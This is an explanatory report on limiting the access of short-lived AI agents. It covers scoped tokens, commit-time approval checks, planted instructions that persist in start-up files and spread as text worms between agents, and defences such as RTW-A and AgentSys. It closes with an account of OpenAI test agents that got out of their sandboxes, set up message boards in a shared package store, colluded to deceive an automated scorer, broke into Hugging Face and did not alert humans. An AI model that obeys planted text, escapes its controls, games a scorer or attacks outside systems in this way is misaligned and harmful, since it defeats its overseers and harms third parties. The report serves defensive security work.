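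The last step uses DPoP (RFC 9449) to bind the token to a key that the harness holds and never exposes to the model. Because DPoP's proof doesn't cover the contents of a request, Silverlock requires the harness to freeze the whole request, check it, and send exactly what it checked. Otherwise, a payment that passed the check at €420 could be changed to €4,200 before it was sent.

A similar gap exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to *AgentCap* (2026), MCP's authorisation rules control access to a tool server but don't standardise checks on the purpose of each call or the origin of its arguments. The harness or the tool server has to make those checks.

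### The Agent Access Model in a nightly job

Silverlock combines these parts in the Agent Access Model and applies it to the nightly reconciliation job. The ceiling lets the agent fetch the payment processor's report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post one summary to the finance team's channel. The agent has no general tool for sending messages or web requests. The access engine checks every action separately, so permission to read one ledger doesn't imply permission to read the other.

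The ceiling can also drop during the task. When the processor's report arrives, the policy classifies it as protected, and the harness holds it back from the model. The system then withdraws the permissions to contact the processor and to open support cases. The harness releases the report only after every component that enforces permissions confirms the change. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because it can remove permissions during a task but never restore them.

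One of the ledgers contains a planted note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey. It had permission to open support cases when the task began, but the harness now rejects the request, and the network control separately blocks a direct connection to the processor. The agent can't send the history through its summary either, because the summary has a fixed format with a status, some totals, and no free text.

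The ratchet prevents what Frontier Model Forum calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data if it follows a single malicious instruction, so the ratchet removes external communication before the agent receives private data.

This protection also prevents some useful work. In Silverlock's example, the agent loses access to the support operation, which exists to handle exceptions, before it reads either ledger. If it then compares the ledgers and finds a discrepancy, it can't report it, and the company would need a separate task to do so. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless actions, and that data can still leak through a compromised approved destination, an output format that allows too much, or a route outside the controls.

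The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture from Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network and computing services the model requires. Silverlock reports no test of it, and no independent test appears to have been published by October 2026. The ratchet and the coordination between harness and network are Silverlock's own requirements and are not part of any existing standard.

### A 15-minute token and a 90-day token

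Replacing a 90-day token with a 15-minute one shortens the period in which a thief can reuse it by a factor of 8,640. If a thief searches the company's logs once a day, at a random time, the chance that a particular 15-minute token is still valid at the first search after its issue is about 1 in 96. A 90-day token would almost certainly still be valid.

The harm doesn't shrink by the same factor. An agent that can copy 1,000 records a second can copy a table of 200,000 supplier records in three minutes and twenty seconds, well within the life of either token. Silverlock warns that monitoring designed for human speed may still be collecting its first samples when the data leaves.

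The table shows what an attacker could reach with each of four kinds of token, assuming that nobody revokes the token and that it isn't bound to a key.

| Token | Prompt injection during the task | Thief finds the token a week later |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers, 90 days | All suppliers | All suppliers |
| All suppliers, 15 minutes | All suppliers | Nothing |
| One supplier, 90 days | One supplier | One supplier |
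| One supplier, 15 minutes | One supplier | Nothing |

A short token lifetime limits later reuse, but only narrow permissions limit misuse during the task. Binding the token to a key and keeping credentials behind a proxy both help protect against token theft, but neither helps when a prompt injection causes the agent itself to misuse its access.

OpenAI points out that teardown may stop a task but miss a token that another service already has. A short expiry also limits the damage in that case.

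### Tasks whose needs are hard to predict

An agent that pays invoices needs much the same permissions each time, so one template can cover thousands of runs. But an agent asked to find out why shipping costs rose could need contracts, emails or warehouse records, and nobody can list in advance everything it will need.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested whether software could predict which permissions a task needs from its description. It used 600 office tasks for an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model learned from 500 tasks and predicted the permissions for the other 100. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9% compared with granting every permission. Adding the predictions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

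The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted. In that configuration, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. The paper's standard for practical use, set before the experiment, was fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting tested for the small model or for Claude Haiku 4.5 met both conditions. An attacker who can alter the task description may be able to obtain extra permissions. The results come from synthetic data and a single independent researcher, but they suggest that predicted permissions are not yet reliable enough to use without a way to request more.

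Asking a person each time has its own weakness. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, which suggests that many people approve them by habit. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, lets an agent borrow extra permissions for a limited time, within bounds set by the owner. The agent pays for them from a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

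$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ rises with repeated requests. The multiplier $s$ is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three elements of the forbidden trifecta and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

In one worked example, a coding agent asked to fix a fault first borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 units a minute. It borrows permission to write only after finding the fault, and returns both permissions after the repair. This uses 93 units of its budget, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for twenty minutes. In a second scenario, a prompt injection makes the agent request access to one private code repository after another. It gets access to eight before the budget blocks the ninth. The budget limits how much private code the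 agent can read, and the ban on the trifecta stops it from publishing any.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and ran no experiments with real agents, so it is unknown whether models would respond to the prices. In a test they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Training may reduce this overreach. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained to use less authority, whose rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The paper still recommends permission gates and sandboxing, since a model that usually avoids using excess authority can fail to do so.

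### Renewals that become standing access

If the platform renews a 15-minute token 96 times a day, the agent effectively has a standing permission. Silverlock's design therefore checks each renewal against the original ceiling and any restrictions added since, and a renewal can't extend the task's maximum length.

A series of new tasks can have the same effect. If every invoice instance receives a fresh token for all suppliers, and at least one instance is always running, there is always a valid token covering every supplier for a prompt injection to exploit. Each token needs to cover only the supplier on the current invoice.

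Permissions can also grow through well-meant reviews. Silverlock proposes regularly reviewing task templates to suggest removing permissions that many successful runs never used and adding ones whose absence caused work to fail. Parkinson and colleagues would suggest making a permission permanent when an agent has borrowed it in a set share of its recent tasks. In both designs, a person has to approve the change. That person needs to be cautious because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. Parkinson and colleagues add that frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

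### Starting a new task to regain a permission

Even if an agent's permissions can only narrow during a task, starting a new task may restore them. Suppose the reconciliation agent has lost the right to open support cases. If it can save its findings in a file and ask the dispatcher for a new task, the next instance may start with full permissions and access to the protected findings. Together, the two instances can leak the data even though each obeyed its own limits.

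Silverlock closes this loophole by making the restrictions follow the data. Work that needs a lost permission requires a newly authorised task in a fresh environment. If protected data enters that task, the new instance starts with the same restrictions, unless an authorised step has reclassified the data as less sensitive. An instance whose inputs have not been classified also starts restricted, or doesn't start at all.

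Parkinson and colleagues attach the restrictions to the session instead. Their system keeps a record of the kinds of material a session has had access to, even after the permission to read that material ends, because the information may still be in the context. Only an owner's request can open a new session, and sub-agents inherit their parent's restrictions and share its budget. In their simulated attack, the agent tried to publish again about fifteen minutes after losing access to the private repositories, and the system still blocked it.

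The permissions can end with the instance, but the record of what it has read must last as long as any of that material might reach another instance. The record must also be stored where the instances can't edit it.

These rules also block some legitimate work. A supplier may ask which of its invoices are unpaid, and answering means reading the email, checking the private ledger and writing to someone outside the company. Parkinson and colleagues would require either an exception approved by the owner or a trusted step that passes cleaned information to a separate session. For the supplier's question, that step could pass on only invoice numbers and payment dates, and the separate session could send them only to the address on file.

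### Actions approved earlier and executed later

At 9:20 Maria approves a €4,200 payment to the paper supplier. At 9:22 she learns that the paper never arrived and withdraws her approval. The invoice instance, which read the approval at 9:21, sends the payment at 9:23. The payment goes through because the instance's token is valid until 9:29 and the amount and account haven't changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes to prevent this with commit-time authorization, a check at the moment an action becomes permanent. The paper appeared in July 2026, and Santos-Grueiro revised it in October. It requires a complete justification $J$ for the exact action, with up to five parts:

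- a grant, meaning an approval that is still in force;
- premises, or facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of the supplier's record;
- dependencies, or earlier steps that must be finished;
- a binding, which ties the approval to this target, operation and content;
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled this line of work.

All the parts must be valid now, and all must belong to the same justification. Writing $V_k(J)$ for "part $k$ of $J$ is valid now", the rule is

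$$\exists J \; \forall k : V_k(J)$$

A weaker check would require only that each part be valid in some justification, or $\forall k \; \exists J : V_k(J)$. Suppose Maria approves the payment under version 7 of the supplier's record. Someone then changes the bank account, which creates version 8. A colleague approves the payment under version 8 but then withdraws the approval. Neither approval now authorizes a payment to the new account, but the weaker check would allow it because Maria's approval is still in force and her colleague's refers to the current version.

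Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, collects signed statements from the services involved and selects one complete justification. The service that makes the change then rechecks that justification in the same indivisible operation, so Maria can't withdraw approval between the check and the change. If a separate service handles approvals, it issues a single-use reservation for the exact action. That reservation can remain valid after Maria withdraws approval, until it expires, so the company still has to choose a short expiry.

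Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories describing this problem in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

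The main experiment gave five models 18 tasks on test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authorisation.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
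| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. Some of the changes with no signal were undetectable, but the models also missed many that they could have found by rereading the record. The status tool helped only if the models used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

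When the service checked authorisation at the moment of the change, no unauthorised action succeeded. This was guaranteed because the service applied the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to score the runs. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In all 12 runs of a coding test where the service checked only the code's version, the GPT and Claude models published their work to a live system after losing approval. With the full authorisation check, they never did so, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system for which they had separate approval, as their instructions suggested.

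A more careful model can't always prevent the problem. In LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, a person can approve an action after the model has requested it, and the software then executes it without calling the model again. In 23 runs where the record changed before execution, LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorised writes. With CommitGate's checks added, it carried out none.

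The checks add little delay. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authorisation program using the same evidence, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. The checks cause more trouble when many instances change the same record. When 16 tried at once, each with approval for the same version, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version and the other approvals were for the old one. If 16 invoice instances tried to update one supplier's record at once, 15 would need fresh approval.

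The protection depends on the company listing every fact that matters and sending every change through the protected service. It also depends on the implementation. Santos-Grueiro reports that another researcher's reconstruction of the method let through 44.5% of invalid changes in a different set of attacks, but notes that the reconstruction used a different policy and final check. The method also doesn't cover information the agent has already disclosed, or a payment that was properly authorised but later turns out to have been a mistake.

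## Files, services and effects that outlive the agent

If the invoice agent makes a payment at 9:23 and the dispatcher ends the instance at 9:24, the payment still stands. Most effects an instance has outside its sandbox also persist, and some can influence later instances.

### What remains after teardown

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) classifies persistent carriers by who can write to them, what causes a system to read them, and which program receives the content. The receiving program determines what the text can do. Software that adds up invoices does not interpret a sentence in the comments column, but a language model may obey it.

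| What remains | Who can write it | Who reads it later | How the reader treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered work, such as a ledger entry | The instance | Staff and later instances | As a fact |
| Start-up files and installed tools | Anyone who can edit the project, sometimes including the agent | Every later instance, often automatically | As instructions, or as code to run |
| Shared services, such as a chat channel | Every person or agent with access | Other people and agents, often within seconds | As messages from colleagues |
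| Things created elsewhere, such as a scheduled job | The instance, and later whoever controls the account | Outside services and their users | As requests from the account's owner |
| Irreversible acts, such as a payment | The instance | The recipient, and anyone who checks the records | As settled business |

Start-up files have the most direct influence on later instances. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md from the project folder at the start of each session, and OpenAI's Codex loads one named AGENTS.md. Teams use these text files to record how they work, but add-ons can also write to them. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an add-on's text usually remains after the user removes the add-on, and the agent can't distinguish it from the user's own entries.

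An installed tool can do harm without persuading the model of anything, because it runs code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool inherits the agent's access to files on the computer, including the agent's memory, documents and stored passwords.

Shared services can connect instances that have separate sandboxes, as a package store did at OpenAI in 2026. Teardown also leaves behind whatever the instance has set up elsewhere. If it scheduled a weekly payment report in the accounting system, that system would keep running the report after the dispatcher revoked the instance's token. An account it opened on a supplier's website would also still work, because the account has its own password. A software package it published would run on strangers' computers with the permissions of whoever installed it. The dispatcher can't clean up what it has no record of, so the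 log needs to list everything the instance creates.

After a mistaken payment or email, the company can only ask for the money back or send a correction. The record of a wrong payment can also mislead later instances, since an agent that finds ten earlier payments to an account has some reason to treat an eleventh as routine.

### How a file carries an instruction to a clean instance

Suppose the company's invoice instances share a file of working notes. On Monday an instance opens a supplier's bill with an instruction to send all disputed bills to a certain outside address. The instance has no dispute to handle, so it sends nothing, but as it finishes it adds the instruction to the notes as a useful tip. Teardown then deletes its context and sandbox and revokes its credential, but the notes remain because they are in a shared folder.

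On Tuesday the dispatcher starts a new instance, and the harness loads the notes along with the company's instructions. This instance has never seen the bill. The line appears among the company's own guidance, and nothing around it indicates that it came from a supplier. When a disputed bill arrives, the instance sends it to the outside address, using a valid credential and a permitted tool.

Zha and Wang call this re-entry. A poisoned memory entry takes the same route, but here the store is a file that nobody thinks of as memory. In their notation, the dangerous sequence is

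$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H}$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "happens before". $W^{\tau}$ is a write that puts tainted content (content an attacker may have influenced) into file $f$. $R^{\uparrow}$ is an exposed read, which brings the file's text into a model's context. $A^{H}$ is a high-risk action, such as sending a message or changing a configuration. The write and the read can happen weeks apart and in different instances. Destroying Monday's instance does not interrupt this sequence, because the file is outside the instance's sandbox.

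An opaque read is safer because it doesn't show the text to a model. For example, a program can check the notes file and return only "valid" or an error code.

### How closely agents follow their files

Tuesday's instance may trust the line more than Monday's did because developers train models to rank a user's instructions above text that tools return, as a defence against prompt injection. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, point out that Claude Code and Codex deliver start-up files as part of a user message, so the model ranks them as instructions. A bill that the agent opens with a tool ranks lower, but if a sentence from it gets into a start-up file, the model ranks that sentence as an instruction too.

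Xu and Wu measured the effect without any attacker. They built 40 small Python projects in which the start-up file prescribed an outdated convention, such as a way of printing messages, while all the existing code used a different one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about handling amounts of money, an exception that is relevant to invoices.

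Adding one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when it conflicts with a file, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This helps with outdated files, but it could also help an attacker who can edit the code.

Agents are more selective about harmful instructions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted rules in the files of Claude Code and Codex and ran each combination of model and rule ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to add code that exposes the user's private key, but Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it eight times. A rule to install an old library with known flaws looked more ordinary. Opus followed it nine times and GPT-5.5 eight times.

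Agents that refused to follow a planted rule didn't always delete it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus rejected the private-key rule every time but never removed it from the file. It usually asked the user whether to delete a planted rule to recommend a certain credit card. An unattended invoice instance that ended with such a question might be gone before anyone answered, and the next instance might run on a weaker model. GPT-5.2 didn't install the old library, but it copied the instruction from a preferences file into AGENTS.md, where every later session would load it.

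Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found much weaker effects. They planted start-up files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering, and gave three combinations of agent and model 36 programming tasks. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. They ran each task only once per condition, so they could not have distinguished a modest effect from chance. In 18 sessions the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it told the developer in only four of them. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided to disregard one file as adversarial and still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

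Researchers agree less on how easily outside text gets into these files. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult in an early exploration. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested writing to the files and acting on them as separate stages, and most of the agent systems failed in more than half of the cases overall. Those 330 cases came from an automated search that screened attacks in trial runs, so an average hostile document would probably succeed less often. Attackers can also try again, and *AgentWorm* (2026) notes that an agent that resists one message may comply with a differently worded one later.

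### Worms that spread through files

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one system to the next. In May 2026 Zha and Wang showed that plain text can spread between agents in the same way. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the maintainers worked on fixes. Agents in all three run for long periods, keep files in a workspace, wake on a schedule and post in shared channels.

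Zha and Wang first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for ways a file's text can reach the model. It found 31 persistent carriers across three frameworks (11, 12 and 8). The frameworks load 26 of them into the user prompt and 5 into the system prompt. Agents obeyed text from the user prompt more often, though the paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower". One explanation it offers is that the user prompt comes immediately before the model's reply.

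Each attack began with one message from an ordinary account. The first agent saved the text in a file that it read on every scheduled run. On its next run, it posted the text in a shared channel, where another agent read it and did the same. The worm infected a chain of three agents in each framework, and another chain of three across different frameworks, without any human action after the first message. Its speed depended mainly on how often the agents ran. An infected agent with few permissions could also get one with more permissions to act for it, because agents tended to trust messages from one another.

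Restricting permissions gave only partial protection. In the framework where Zha and Wang tested this, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the first agent's files. Turning off file writing kept the worm out of those files but didn't stop it from spreading. Only a configuration too restrictive for normal work prevented both.

The experiments show that the route exists, but give little evidence of how often current agents would comply. The two models in the comparison, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both are old by 2026 standards. Zha and Wang also don't claim that every deployment of the frameworks is vulnerable. An invoice instance that runs once, can't edit its start-up files and can't post in shared channels would give such a worm few ways to persist or spread.

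Their proposed defence, RTW-A, protects different carriers at different points. The runtime, which is the software that carries out the agent's reads and actions, labels outside content as tainted. It also labels anything a model writes after reading such content. It then applies the rule

$$\mathrm{Tainted}(f) \wedge R^{\uparrow}(f) \wedge \mathrm{HighCap} \Rightarrow \mathrm{deny}$$

so a model that can still take high-risk actions ($\mathrm{HighCap}$) can't read a tainted file. Files that define the agent's identity and rules are sealed, and only a signed update from an administrator can change them. Notes have to pass a check before they become trusted memory. Finally, an agent that has to read outside material, such as an email, loses its high-risk permissions or needs approval to use them. Silverlock's ratchet works in a similar way but responds to private data, whereas this rule responds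 to untrusted text.

Zha and Wang prove that these rules prevent the full sequence of write, read and action. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every exposed read and high-risk action, that labels last across sessions, and that the model can't remove them. In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no figures for delays or lost tasks. The rules could considerably disrupt an invoice agent, which would lose its high-risk permissions whenever it opened a bill, because every bill is outside text. Zha and Wang allow a fixed check outside the model to restore those permissions. For an invoice agent, that check could compare the bill with the purchase order.

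### Making a hand-off safer

If each invoice instance needs to leave something for the next, the company can replace free-form notes with fixed types of data. In RTW-A, a model's notes go into a store of candidates that no instance loads automatically. The runtime promotes candidate $c$ to trusted memory only if it passes every part of a test:

$$\mathrm{Schema}(c) \wedge \mathrm{SourceAllowed}(c) \wedge \mathrm{ScopeAllowed}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Auth}(c) \le A_{\max} \wedge \mathrm{TTL}(c) \le T_{\max}$$

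The note must have an approved format, come from an allowed source and apply to an allowed range of work. Its authority and lifetime must stay within set limits. "Supplier 4417 writes dates with the month first, valid for 90 days" could pass, but "Send disputed bills to this address" would fail because the format has no place for future instructions.

Start-up files and templates should be read-only for the instances that use them, with the restriction enforced outside the sandbox. Instances can submit proposals for changes. They should also be unable to alter provenance labels, which record where content came from, and these labels have to follow the content when an agent copies it. When GPT-5.2 moved the planted instruction into AGENTS.md, a label attached only to the old file would have been lost.

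Someone should then review each proposal before it gains authority. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing start-up files as carefully as code and keeping every change visible. A reviewer who sees that a new line about disputed bills came from a supplier's email has a good chance of stopping it. Automatic scanners are a weaker safeguard. Hu and colleagues tested several on 1,300 purpose-built malicious tools and 5,727 real tools with malicious code added. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

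The company can also divide the work so that the agent that reads outside text can't do much with it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested this on programming repairs in *Authority Is Not a String*, using a system called CapScope. CapScope sets the permissions for the whole task from the user's request and the file names before any agent reads the project's contents. Each sub-agent receives only part of those permissions, so one that runs tests can't edit the source code. Planted instructions took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other permission schemes. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. CapScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has, or prevent private data from leaking through a permitted read combined with a permitted write.

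### Workers that return only a few values

In February 2026, Wen, Xiao and colleagues introduced AgentSys, which restricts what a worker can pass back to the main agent. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it wants, such as the supplier number, amount and due date from a bill. A short-lived worker reads the tool's output and fills them in. The worker doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history, and the main agent never sees the raw output. Because the main agent chooses the fields first, malicious instructions in a bill can't make it ask for more.

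A worker may need further tools to find a value. If it tries to use one that could change something, a second model, the validator, checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives the request and a list of calls, but none of the tools' raw output. If it rejects the call, another model edits the tool's output to remove anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a set limit.

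Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the table, each arrow goes from the percentage without AgentSys to the percentage with it.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.7 → 0.8 | 63.5 → 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7 → 2.5 | 70.9 → 76.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.8 → 0.3 | 84.8 → 74.9 |
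| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.8 → 1.2 | 86.3 → 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 → 4.1 | 74.5 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1 → 3.5 | 38.2 → 26.4 |

The paper's main results use GPT-4o mini, where AgentSys slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks but used about four times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. Performance fell on four of the other five models. GPT-5.1 resisted most attacks without AgentSys, so adding it prevented few further attacks and caused about one additional task in ten to fail.

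Much of the protection comes from keeping raw text away from the main agent. Without the validator and the cleaning step, attacks on GPT-4o mini still succeeded only 2.2% of the time, though the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell to 56.1%. With both in place but no separate workers, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. The experiments with no defence suggest why the separation matters. In tasks with four tool calls, a malicious instruction succeeded 61% of the time when it was in the first result and 15% when it was in the second, because the earlier instruction stayed in the context for every later decision.

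Attacks designed against AgentSys succeeded more often, in 2.1% of all cases and 6.9% of banking cases. Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys within single tasks, not in hand-offs from one instance to the next. A company could apply the design to a hand-off by having a worker read the previous instance's notes and return only the fields the new instance requests.

### False values, code and prose

In AgentSys, the main agent declares types for the fields to guide the worker, but the software doesn't enforce them. The main agent accepts any result that is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still contain an instruction, such as a command placed after a supplier's name. A stricter design for invoices would accept only supplier numbers already on file, real dates and amounts within a set range.

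Even a strict format doesn't guarantee that a value is true. A thief's bank account number also has the right length and passes the usual arithmetic check. The company has to verify the number through a source the bill's author doesn't control, such as the existing supplier record or a call to a telephone number already on file.

Some hand-offs can't fit into fields. An instance that continues a programming project has to read the code, including any comments a hostile contributor has added. Tests help to check code but miss a lot. In experiments by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 80% to 92% of results passed the functional tests in every condition, yet in about one in seven pairs of attempts at the same task, one was secure and the other wasn't. Other hand-offs need prose. If an instance has worked out why a supplier's totals never match the purchase orders, the next instance needs that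 explanation. An agent exploring an unfamiliar problem also can't always list the fields it wants before it has read anything.

In these cases the company can let the next instance read the free text but give it fewer permissions. For example, it could draft a letter to the supplier without being able to send it. A person could then check the letter, and the mail system could restrict delivery to the address on file.

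## The 2026 case of isolated agents sharing a package store

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate containers left messages for one another in a shared package store. Hundreds of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote the material that later agents read and acted on, and no outsider planted the first message. Persistent state can therefore be dangerous even when nobody is attacking the system.

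Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report covering the incident from the first signs in the spring to the clean-up. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

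### Separate containers and one store

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a given program through a given flaw. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the program. OpenAI runs the test without some of the safeguards in its products to measure the most a model can do.

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. To keep the containers from fetching software packages directly from the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal store that fetched packages for them. Many runs used the same credential for this store, and the agents could both read from it and write to it. An invoice company would have much the same arrangement if its forty instances each had their own sandbox but shared a folder of software libraries that any of them could change.

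| Part of an ephemeral design | In OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| Separate context | Yes |
| Separate sandbox | Yes, though some agents got out of theirs |
| Separate credential | No, many runs shared one for the store until early July |
| Separate storage | No, the runs shared writable storage |
| Short life | Not always, as some runs lasted for days |

### The first message board

On 8 May an agent in a training run needed online files to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. While looking for a way to reach them, it left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents did not exploit a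 security flaw to build it, because the shared credential already let them write files.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and the internet. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. Over the next week they gave themselves a lasting user account and the ability to run their own commands there.

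A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. Responders investigated and found the unauthorised account. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and launched a rebuilt store on 6 July. New runs no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the method the agents had used to gain administrator rights. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that switching to a new store erased all the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July.

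These repairs would have suited an ordinary break-in, but they did not stop agents from writing to places other agents could read. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the board existed or that the messages were important.

### The second board

On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. They needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared credential had not closed the channel.

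The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could not produce the flag. It had also seen from activity in the store that many other agents were running, and it asked them for help. It did not know that some of them had started a different board about five hours earlier.

Within three hours of this first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority.

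The board's users were mainly agents that could not complete their tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

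### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents obtained private data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker system to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access that day. About 700 agents took part.

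OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, although they did not check its results carefully. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most of the agents seem to have had both aims.

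Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and by the following day the investigation had connected OpenAI's agents to the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week, and judges its monitoring inadequate.

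### Knowledge that outlived the runs

Ending a run deleted its context, but the agents had already put much of what they knew in the store. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining reasoning budget. PHASEONE10841 decided the new agent could take over its research and posted its notes. The new agent read them and skipped a piece of work that PHASEONE10841 had already done.

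It then became one of the main organisers. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work derived from its assignments. Anthropic's programming agents also leave one another notes, but the developer designs that hand-off. In OpenAI's tests, no dispatcher arranged the hand-off, and nobody checked what the notes contained.

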